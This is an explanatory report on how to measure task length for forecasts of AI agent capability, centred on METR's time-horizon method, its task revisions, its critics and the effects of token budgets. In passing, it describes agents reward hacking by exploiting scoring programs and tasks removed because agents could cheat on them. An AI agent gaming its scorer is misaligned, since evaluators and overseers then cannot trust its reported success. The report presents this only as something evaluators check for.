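# Choosing the Unit of Task Length for Forecasts of AI Agent Capability

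## What a task-length forecast measures and what its unit must do

A task-length forecast predicts what AI agents will be able to do by extrapolating the length of the tasks they can complete. An AI agent is a language model that works through a job in steps, running commands and reading the results, without human guidance between steps. The best-known forecasts build on work by METR, a research nonprofit. In March 2025 its staff charted the length of the software tasks that each leading model since 2019 could complete, and found that the length had grown exponentially. Such a chart needs a unit of length, and there are at least five candidates: the time a human expert would need, the time the agent takes, and the tokens, actions or money it uses.

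### One task in five units

Suppose a shop's software writes a file of orders every night, and the file has begun to omit orders placed close to midnight. The task is to find the fault, repair it and show that the program passes its tests. A skilled programmer who has never seen the code needs two hours. Two AI agents also complete the task, with the results below. All the figures are invented.

| Unit | First agent | Second agent |
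|---|---|---|
| Human-expert time | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Clock time | 12 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Tokens | 1.5 million | 4 million |
| Actions | 40 | 110 |
| Money | $3 | $5 |

Human-expert time is how long a skilled person, new to the project, takes to complete the task. Clock time is the time that passes while the agent runs. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of a word, that a language model reads or writes, and AI companies bill by the token. An action is one step the agent takes in its environment, such as opening a file or running the tests. The money in the last row is the bill for the run.

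A language model only produces text. The scaffold, the software around the model, turns that text into actions by giving the model tools, feeding the results back and managing its steps. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of about 1,500 papers, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold. Evaluators usually also set a token budget, the most tokens an agent may use on a task before the scaffold stops it. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview recorded in September 2025, David Rein of METR said that METR's budget was about 8 million tokens, roughly six times the length of the Bible, and that agents took something like 10 to 50 actions on the longer tasks.

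Only the first row of the table, human-expert time, is the same for both agents. It measures the task, and someone can determine it before any agent tries the task. The other four rows measure the run, so they change whenever somebody changes the model, the scaffold or the budget, even though the fault in the shop's software is the same. They also need not change in proportion to one another. The second agent took almost three times as long as the first but cost less than twice as much.

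Some units can measure either the task or the run, depending on what one counts. A fee that the shop offers for the repair exists before any agent starts, so it measures the task, while the bill for the agent's tokens measures the run. Actions are harder to classify. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of steps it requires, and treat that number as a property of the task. But an evaluator cannot look up how many steps the midnight bug requires, and can only count the steps that agents took, which were 40 for one agent and 110 for another.

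### The time horizon

METR's measure, the time horizon, combines how long tasks take human experts with how often an AI agent succeeds at them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks and estimated the human-expert time for each, mostly by timing people. The shortest tasks, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, took seconds. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes, and speeding up a program for testing stock trades took eight hours. The researchers then ran AI agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each agent relating its chance of success to human-expert time. An agent's time horizon is the human-expert time at which its curve passes through a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

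The curve is a logistic one:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's human-expert time, h is the agent's 50% horizon and b is the slope. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and the chance of success is one half, whatever the slope. When t is smaller than h, the chance is better than half, and b sets how quickly it changes with task length. Because the formula uses logarithms, the chance of success for a given slope depends on the ratio of h to t, not their difference in minutes.

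For an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 1, using natural logarithms, the formula reduces to 4 / (4 + t), with t in hours. The agent has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, 50% for a four-hour task and 20% for a sixteen-hour task, so its 80% horizon is one hour. With a slope of 2, the 80% horizon would be two hours. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes of about 0.8 to 1.

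Many buyers of AI labour want a success rate above 80%. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) observes that some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. On the imaginary agent's curve, the 98% horizon is just under five minutes, but that figure comes from the curve's assumed shape. METR warns that fitting horizons at 99% would require much larger and cleaner sets of tasks.

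The 10 hours in an agent's 10-hour horizon refer to how long the task takes a human. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page on which the organisation posts its estimates, rejects the common misreading that the agent works alone for 10 hours. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go, and they have less to look up. An agent with a 10-hour horizon might therefore finish a 10-hour task in an hour or two. A long run is not a sign of a long horizon either, because an agent that keeps repeating failed actions can continue until its budget runs out. Kwa and colleagues reviewed 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and attributed 12 of them to this kind of repetition.

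Agents tend to succeed consistently at some tasks near their 50% horizon and fail consistently at others, so the 50% is not an even chance on each task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take human experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports the same pattern across 26 AI systems. When a system attempted a task several times, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each attempt were an independent draw. So running a failed agent again often does not help, and a user who knows which kinds of task the agent can do knows more than someone who knows only the horizon.

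### What counts as one task

A measure of task length should not count several short tasks joined together as one long task. METR requires a task to be a coherent piece of work that people cannot trivially split into independent parts. Under this rule, a thousand separate one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. METR applies the same reasoning to searching a 10-million-word text for a few facts, since many readers could divide up the pages. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

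The rule separates the units sharply. Suppose that one of the maths problems costs an agent 100,000 tokens and 20 cents (invented figures again). A thousand of them cost 100 million tokens and $200. The clock time may hardly change, because a thousand copies of the agent can work side by side. The human-expert time, under METR's rule, is still one hour. Somebody who reports that an agent system used 100 million tokens on a project has therefore said very little about its time horizon, at least until they explain how far the work divided into parts. (The chance of getting all thousand answers right is a separate matter, and depends on how errors compound.)

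The rule works well at the extremes and less well in between. Most projects that take people months can be partly divided, and people do them in teams. METR concedes in its January note that the tasks in its suite are self-contained and that none involves going back and forth with a human. It says there is no right answer to whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager or someone who works entirely alone. A forecast of horizons of months or years has the same ambiguity, however well the line fits the data so far.

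### From a length to a forecast

A benchmark score can't exceed 100 percent, and models often reach that limit soon after the benchmark appears. Scores on the harder benchmark that replaces it can't be compared with the old ones. Task length has no upper limit, and it puts a three-second question and an eight-hour project on the same scale, so a forecaster can fit a single trend line to results from years of models and extend it to a future date.

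The slope of that line gives the doubling time, which is how long the frontier horizon (the horizon of the best models available) takes to double, measured by model release date. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to early 2025, and Rein tentatively estimated four months for models since 2024.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes one such forecast. In January 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend of a little less than two doublings a year pointed to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, allowed for a recent speed-up and guessed 24 hours. By early March, METR had put the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, and Cotra judged her forecast much too low with ten months still to run.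 She could check her forecast against METR's measurements because it had a unit. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, though, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

### Five tests for a unit

A unit suits a forecast if someone can fix it before the run, it orders tasks by difficulty, it keeps its meaning as models change, evaluators can measure it at the frontier, and it is relevant to the decision at hand. No unit easily meets all five conditions.

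Fixing a task's length before the run keeps the measure independent of the agent's performance. If length were the number of tokens an agent used, a new model that repaired the midnight bug with half the tokens would seem to have done a shorter task, and progress would look like decline. Failed runs are also a problem, because the tokens an agent used before giving up don't show how many it needed. Human-expert time avoids both problems. A measure of the run can avoid them only if the evaluator sets it in advance as a budget and records what the agent achieves within it.

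A unit may fail to order tasks by difficulty, so its ordering has to be checked against data. Human-expert time does fairly well on METR's tasks. In the original data, its logarithm accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success rates. But when Nguyen and Fithian used AI systems' successes and failures to estimate how hard each of 228 METR tasks was for those systems, they found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Price can do worse. OpenAI tested models on freelance software jobs with real fees, and according to METR's January note, the size of the fee did not correlate with success. The note's author had expected fees to track engineers' hours and does not know why there was no correlation.

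A unit that keeps its meaning over time lets a forecaster compare the models of 2019 with those of today. Action counts work badly for this comparison. Rein said that GPT-2, the OpenAI model at the start of METR's chart, fails completely inside an agent scaffold, so METR had to test it another way. One option he described was to compare the probabilities the model assigned to each answer to a multiple-choice question, which involves no actions to count. Human-expert time does cover the whole period, but Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. They add that there is no reason in advance to expect tasks longer than today's to follow the same trend line.

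Human-expert time is weakest as a unit when measuring the most capable agents. Tokens can be counted on a run of any size, but a horizon estimate needs tasks that the best agents still fail, with a trustworthy human time for each. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its page that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. The results had also become more sensitive to method. METR (2026) reported in a March note that correcting one modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and earlier models' by less. METR has since added much longer tasks, but in their November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) still describe those capabilities as getting harder to measure. The trend is more reliable than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's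 time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The most useful unit depends on who is making the decision. A manager choosing between an agent and a contractor needs to know the cost, and a security team that hopes to stop a misbehaving agent while it is acting needs to know how fast it works. A horizon in human-expert time gives neither the agent's cost nor its speed. Horizons also depend on the kind of task. According to METR's January note, those for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Even within technical work, a horizon measured on one set of tasks may not apply to another. Newsroom America's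 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting that OpenAI's models do worse on real tasks assigned by OpenAI employees than on the tasks in METR's original suite, and that people disagree about how to interpret the gap.

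## Timing human experts to measure how hard a task is

The time human experts take on a task depends on who attempts it, what they already know and how the evaluator handles failed attempts. The case for using this time to measure difficulty rests on an observation in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that introduced the time horizon, that agents seem to have more trouble stringing many actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single step. If that is right, tasks that take people longer should also be harder for agents, and an evaluator can measure difficulty in advance by timing people.

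### Choosing the tasks and timing people

METR uses tasks that are self-contained, have clear instructions and produce a result that a program can score. The original 170 tasks came from three collections. HCAST supplied 97 varied software tasks that take people from one minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench supplied seven machine learning research problems, each lasting eight hours. METR also wrote 66 single-step tasks of 1 to 30 seconds so that the chart could include models from before 2023.

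METR then pays people, known as baseliners, to attempt the tasks. They are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and most attended universities in the world's top 100. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. For the original estimates, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

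The human time of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If three programmers repair the shop's midnight bug in one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours, while the ordinary average is two hours and 20 minutes. One very slow person affects the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. The geometric mean also suits the logistic curve, which uses the logarithm of time, because the logarithm of a geometric mean is the average of the logarithms.

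METR's calculation excludes failed attempts, which were common on the longer tasks. Baseliners succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at those tasks, compared with 236 of 249 at the single-step ones. If a fourth programmer gave up on the midnight bug after five hours, METR's figure would still be two hours. Counting that person as needing at least five hours would raise the figure to two and a half hours or more.

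For some tasks, METR has no reliable time from a baseliner, perhaps because too few people succeeded, so it uses an expert's estimate or the time somebody took while checking the task for faults. Kwa and colleagues relied on researchers' estimates for 21 tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the 228 tasks in the later set, or about 66, have no valid baseline. For the RE-Bench problems, METR instead fixes the time at eight hours and measures the score. An agent succeeds if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

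### What the baseliners don't know

Baseliners, the human experts METR times, are as new to a project as a new employee or freelancer would be. Someone who has maintained the software for years may guess at once where a bug is, while a baseliner first has to work out how the program fits together. METR therefore says its times probably overstate how long an expert would need in their everyday work.

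Kwa and colleagues measured the size of this effect on a small set of repairs to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, so a repair that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer about 7 to 24 minutes. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times but were lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted, which makes sense, since an agent also starts with no knowledge of the code. A newcomer's time therefore seems to be the better predictor of what agents can do. But a manager who wants to compare an agent with experienced staff has to divide METR's horizon by a large and uncertain number.

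The choice of people to time can change how fast horizons appear to grow, as well as how long they are. SWE-bench Verified is a popular set of repairs to public software projects, with time estimates meant for an experienced maintainer. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons calculated from it doubled about every 70 days, while horizons on METR's own tasks doubled every 143 days for models of 2024. One possible reason is that the estimates understate a contractor's time more on the easy repairs than on the hard ones. Horizons would then be much too short for the early, weaker models and about right for the later ones, so growth would look faster than it was.

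### From success rates to a trend line

METR first tries a new model on a small practice set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. It then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set (the 2025 paper used about eight runs), with a limit on tokens and time for each run. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which an agent passes by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task, and correct the results. The process involves around a thousand runs and usually takes at least one to two weeks.

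METR fits the logistic curve to these results. Many tasks are variants of one another, so it groups them into families and weights each task by one over the square root of the family's size. Nine variants therefore count as three tasks. METR then plots each model's 50% horizon against the date the developer announced the model, and fits a straight line to the logarithms of the frontier horizons. Nguyen and Fithian, who criticise other parts of the method, point out that these dates play no part in estimating the horizons, so the exponential trend comes from the data.

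Kwa and colleagues trust the trend line more than any single point on it because tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for models. If METR happens to pick unusually hard one-hour tasks, every model's horizon comes out too short, but the slope hardly changes. Their doubling time of 207 days had a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days, which is proportionally much narrower than the interval around most individual horizons.

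The logistic curve is a convenient choice. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a public collection of mathematical programming problems and compared it with assuming that the chance of success decays exponentially as human time increases. The two approaches ranked the models very similarly and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. They differ more on tasks far from the horizon. The imaginary agent with a 4-hour horizon and a slope of 1 has a 20% chance on a 16-hour task under the logistic curve, but a 6% chance under exponential decay, where its chance of success halves with every four hours of human time.

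### From seven months to 3.6

Five months after METR published its seven-month doubling time, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, but about 185 in 2024 and about 135 in 2025, so the trend seemed to be getting steeper.

According to *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 in January 2026, bringing the total to 228. Most of the removals and revisions dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that agents could easily cheat on. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the doubling times changed as follows, with 95% confidence intervals where METR gave them.

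| Models included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 197 days, using the original estimates for models before 2023 |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time depends more on the start date than on the change of tasks. On the original tasks alone, it is 196 days if the trend line starts in 2019 and 109 days if it starts in 2024. The new tasks also made recent progress look faster, because they lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of new ones.

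| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks (minutes) | 50% horizon, Time Horizon 1.1 (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Opus 4.5's horizon was 34 times as long as GPT-4's on the original task set and 89 times as long on the updated set, though neither model had changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things. It also changed the software it uses to run the agents, but attributes little of the difference to that. The new doubling times fall within the old confidence intervals, but this offers only limited reassurance, because those intervals show how much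 the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks were the same.

According to Newsroom America, the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, some of which require judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the frontier horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

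Most of the apparent near-doubling in the speed of progress since the seven-month estimate had already happened by January. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which lies between the January figures for models since 2023 and models since 2024. Much of the apparent acceleration comes from leaving out the slower years before 2023. News coverage of the update adds to the confusion by giving four months as the doubling time in the original chart. That is close to January's figure for models since 2023, but the estimate METR published in March 2025 was seven months. Anyone who quotes a doubling time should give the years it covers.

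The estimate of a working-week (40-hour) horizon is also much less precise than the trend. If its interval had the same proportions as the one for Claude Opus 4.6, it would run from about 18 to 220 hours. The longer tasks in the November update should help narrow the interval if their human times are reliable.

### Whether difficulty rises steadily with human time

When METR fits a logistic curve in the logarithm of human time, it assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by estimating the difficulty of each task separately from its human time. They used item-response theory, a set of methods that examiners use to work out, from a table of right and wrong answers, how able each student is and how hard each question is. For an AI system with ability a and a task with difficulty d, the chance of success p follows

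log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b·d

where b is the same for every system. The difficulty d is then a function of human time, plus an allowance for the task's family and another for the task itself. METR's function is a straight line in the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian used a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, which could bend wherever the data required it but could not slope downwards. Apart from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, the fitted curve was close to a straight line.

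A flexible curve can fit noise, so they tested it on results that had not been used to fit it. They divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted the curve to four and predicted the outcomes in the fifth, repeating this until every group had served as the test. In the pooled results, the bent curve did better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures of accuracy. For most individual systems, however, the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance.

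Most of the gain came from six systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of their new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. In the flat part of the curve, an agent is nearly as likely to succeed at a 15-minute task as at a 4-minute one, so a few extra successes or failures can move its horizon a long way. This may be why GPT-4's horizon fell by more than half when METR changed the tasks. This sensitivity also affects the trend, because a trend line that starts in 2023 starts with GPT-4. For the strongest models, the straight and bent lines give almost the same horizons.

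Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each system's ability, a, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. So METR's chart may accurately show how fast ability on these tasks has grown, but be less accurate about the minutes and hours on its axis. That is somewhat reassuring for forecasters, but an agent's success rate on ten-minute jobs is a better guide to whether it can do them.

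### How errors in the human times carry through

Nguyen and Fithian took the human times as given, while ErnestScribbler kept METR's basic model and examined what happens if the times are wrong. METR enters each task's time as an exact number, even if it comes from two people or from a guess. The reanalysis treated the times as uncertain and carried that uncertainty through to the horizons and the doubling time. This widened the confidence intervals around the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, since people who failed would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded.

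Such changes barely affect the doubling time. If every human time is too short by a factor of 2.3, every horizon is too short by the same factor, and correcting the times shifts the whole line up on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. An error of that size is about 1.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling it changes the date at which agents reach a given horizon by a little over four months.

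An error that grows with the length of the task would be worse. ErnestScribbler raises the possibility that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger baseliners, which would cause such an error. The public data can't rule this out. Suppose that the time for a five-minute task is right, but that a typical baseliner would need ten hours for a task that METR lists at five. The two tasks are then 6.9 doublings apart instead of 5.9. If models appeared to double their task length every seven months over that range, they actually doubled it every six. METR could test for this by publishing which baseliners attempted which tasks, and ErnestScribbler has asked for the data.

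### Human time in other kinds of work

METR's tasks are mostly about software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In July 2025, Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng of METR extended the method to other domains in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* They found similar exponential trends, but the horizons started at very different lengths and were much shorter for visual computer use. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

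In some domains, the time a task takes humans is a poor predictor of whether AI systems succeed at it. Kwa and Cheng found little correlation between the two on tasks that involved understanding videos, and concluded that a time horizon was not a sound measure there. One plausible explanation is that even an easy question about a two-hour film may take a person two hours, because they have to watch it. Nguyen and Fithian cite a second case, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) by Matthias Mertens and colleagues, which also found that human time predicted success poorly, based on thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on tasks from the labour market.

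A horizon is misleading in a domain where human time has little relation to an AI model's success. Suppose a new model raises the success rate on tasks at the old model's horizon from 50% to 60%, and the slope of the logistic curve stays the same. With a slope of 1, this improvement multiplies the horizon by 1.5. With a slope of 0.1, as in such a domain, the same improvement multiplies it by 58. Before quoting a horizon in a new field, a forecaster should therefore check that success falls clearly as human time rises.

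Even where human time predicts success, the measured horizon depends on which people were timed. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* describes its horizons as summaries of one benchmark, which depend on the human baseline, the kind of task and the mix of attempts available for each model.

### Objections to the times and the tasks

Critics have challenged METR's chart since it appeared. Nguyen and Fithian note that many question whether the tasks are representative and whether the human times are well measured and have a clear meaning. The essays they cite include Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR Graph* (2026) and *How to game the METR plot* (2025), by the LessWrong author shash42.

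The human times are open to criticism because about half of the attempts at the longer tasks failed, over a quarter of the times are not from baseliners, and a typical task has only about four attempts behind it. The best reply is ErnestScribbler's result that the doubling time hardly depends on the human times. That result addresses an objection to the trend, but it doesn't justify claiming that a model has a horizon of exactly five hours, and neither do METR's own confidence intervals.

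A developer could also inflate its model's horizon by training on the kinds of task that METR uses, without making the model much better at other work. This could happen by accident, because programming tasks with automatic tests are useful for training. Few tasks lie near the frontier horizon at any one time, so success on a handful of them can change the estimate a lot. METR keeps some tasks private, requires companies hosting open models for its tests to retain no data, and checks runs for reward hacking. These precautions protect against leaked answers and cheating, but not against training on similar work. A better check is whether models also improve on tasks that no developer could have prepared for. METR's repairs to its own software were tasks of this kind, and agents did about as well on them as the contractors' times predicted, although the set was small.

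Whether the tasks represent real work is harder to settle. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works or whether resources are limited. Among tasks that took humans the same amount of time, agents did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks. These results suggest that agents might have shorter time horizons on real work, but that those horizons might grow at about the same rate. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

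Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the trend differs too. He compares horizons based on benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use in their own work. At an 80% success rate, he puts the benchmark-based horizons at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the frontier on 1 September 2026, he compares an estimate of 26.7 hours with an OpenAI figure of about 12 minutes, which is 133 times smaller. He also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolating METR's trend would suggest.

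Some of the gap may come from the method. Naam's benchmark horizons are converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score that doesn't include human time, rather than measured directly on METR's tasks. Naam acknowledges that critics have questioned this index, and that some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible. The two sets of figures may also reflect different people's time. If OpenAI's figures refer to employees who know the project well, the 5-to-18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers could account for a large part of a 33-fold gap. It could not explain a difference in growth unless employees also changed the kinds of work they gave the models. Four months of data from one company is limited evidence compared with several years of METR's, but it comes from the kind of work that forecasters most want to predict.

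### When the tasks run out

The most pressing weakness of human-expert time is that it requires timed tasks that the best agents still fail. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took contractors eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 increased the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31, but baseliners had timed only 5 of the 31, compared with 6 of the original 14. The lengths assigned to the longest tasks were therefore mainly estimates.

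By February 2026 the best agents were completing much of what remained. Cotra counted 19 software tasks in the set with estimated times above eight hours. Opus 4.6 completed 14 of them at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. With so few failures, the fitted curve crosses 50% near the edge of the data or beyond it, where one or two tasks can change the estimated horizon. The upper end of Opus 4.6's interval was more than 12 times the lower end. The ratio was about three for Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose horizon was an hour, a length at which the set had many tasks.

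These symptoms can appear in any set of tasks that uses human time. A horizon estimate is hard to use on its own, so before relying on a new one, a forecaster should check how many tasks are longer than the reported horizon, how many of those someone has timed, what share of them the agent completes, and how wide the interval is.

Timing experts on longer tasks takes a lot of skilled labor. Four attempts at a 40-hour task take 160 hours, about a month of one person's work, and some of those attempts will fail. Thirty such tasks would take 4,800 hours, nearly twice the total for the original study. Having experts estimate the length of each task takes less time, but then the unit depends on their guesses about tasks that nobody has done under test conditions.

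Cotra raises another difficulty, which better funding wouldn't remove. Because people can divide up most projects that take months, she suspects that few software projects are single long tasks in the way that fixing a simple bug is a single hour-long task, and that many are bundles of tasks lasting a few weeks each. Her colleague Tom has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time that a large team would need. By that measure, the midnight bug would still take about two hours, since extra programmers would mostly get in each other's way, but a project of ten person-months might take a well-organised team six weeks. Because long projects would measure shorter while short tasks stayed about the same, the same agents would show a slower trend.

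## Setting a token budget and counting tokens

An agent's horizon also depends on how many tokens the evaluator lets it use, even when the evaluator times people carefully. The number of tokens an agent used measures the length of its run, as with the 1.5 million and 4 million tokens in the midnight-bug example. A token budget is instead a condition of the test, like the time limit in an exam, and the horizon is still measured in human-expert time. Forecasters can use a trend in tokens used to predict how much text agents will process. To predict how hard a task agents will complete within a given budget, they need a trend in horizons, which can differ from one budget to another.

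### Which tokens to count

A language model has no memory from one action to the next, so the scaffold resends the history of the run each time. There are three main kinds of token. Output tokens are those the model writes, including any reasoning before its answer. New input is text sent to the model for the first time, such as a file it has just opened. Cached input is history that the provider has already processed and can reuse cheaply. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) broke down Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs on software repairs and found that cached input was the largest category at every stage, in both tokens and cost.

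Because of this re-reading, the total grows much faster than the work. If each of n actions adds a tokens to the history, the model processes a tokens at the first action, 2a at the second and so on:

total tokens = a × n(n + 1) / 2

Suppose the first agent on the midnight bug added 1,800 tokens per action and the second added 655. Each would finish with a history of about 72,000 tokens, so they would have read and written about the same amount of new text. But the first agent's 40 actions would come to about 1.5 million tokens, and the second agent's 110 actions would come to 4 million. The second total is 2.7 times larger only because that agent worked in smaller steps.

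Evaluators count tokens in different ways. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) counts all input, output and reasoning tokens towards an agent's budget, but compares the efficiency of models by output tokens alone. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) weights tokens, counting an output token as two new input tokens and a cached token as a tenth of a new input token. If a third of the new text in the midnight-bug runs was output, the agents' weighted totals would be about 240,000 and 490,000, and the gap between them would shrink from 2.7-fold to about twofold.

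The same budget can therefore be tight under one counting rule and generous under another. *Agent in a Bottle* gives each run 5 million weighted tokens, or about 31 million unweighted tokens at the first agent's mix. An evaluator who publishes separate counts for the three kinds of token lets readers apply their own weights. The total should also include tokens from any calls the agent makes to other copies of the model.

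### Why counts from different models are not the same quantity

Developers split text into tokens differently, so the same file can have a different token count for each model. The computation per token also varies with the size of the model. Prices give a rough idea of how much runs with the same token count can differ. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, ran cyberattack simulations of 100 million tokens each. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

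Models also differ in how many tokens they use on the same task. Bai and colleagues ran eight models in one scaffold on the 500 repairs in SWE-bench Verified. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The ranking by token use was much the same on the 230 problems that all eight models solved, so solving harder problems does not fully explain the extra tokens. The models that used fewer tokens opened and edited fewer files. For some of the others, about half of all file actions repeated an earlier action on the same file.

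On the circuit-design tasks in *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), GPT-6 Astra averaged a score of 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while GLM-5.3 averaged 0.48 with 34.5 million.

### How much runs of the same problem differ

The token count varies from run to run even when the model, scaffold and problem are fixed. Bai and colleagues had each model attempt each problem four times. The highest of the four counts was about twice the lowest on average, and up to 30 times the lowest in extreme cases. The problems that used the most tokens also varied the most between runs, so a single run is an especially poor guide to the length of a long job.

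Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each problem by cost and found that accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then stopped rising. The expensive runs contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. Agents also tended to use more tokens when they were not making progress. Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more tokens on the 100 problems that every model failed than on the problems that every model solved, though for GPT-5 the difference was under half a million.

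This does not show that a larger budget is useless. An agent that looks in the wrong file first will run longer and be less likely to succeed, but stopping it sooner would not have helped. An evaluator has to vary the budget to measure its effect.

### What larger budgets add

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom work at AISI, did this on seven benchmarks. Their main experiment used six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, in one simple scaffold. Each model attempted each task ten times, five with feedback from the scaffold on whether each submitted answer was correct and five without. Agents could submit up to 999 answers, but the scaffold stopped a run after three or more equivalent answers in a row. When the history grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary.

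The researchers compared their budgets with those evaluators usually allow. Some published limits were in turns or hours, so the researchers estimated how many tokens an agent would use within them.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
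| TerminalBench | Command-line jobs | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

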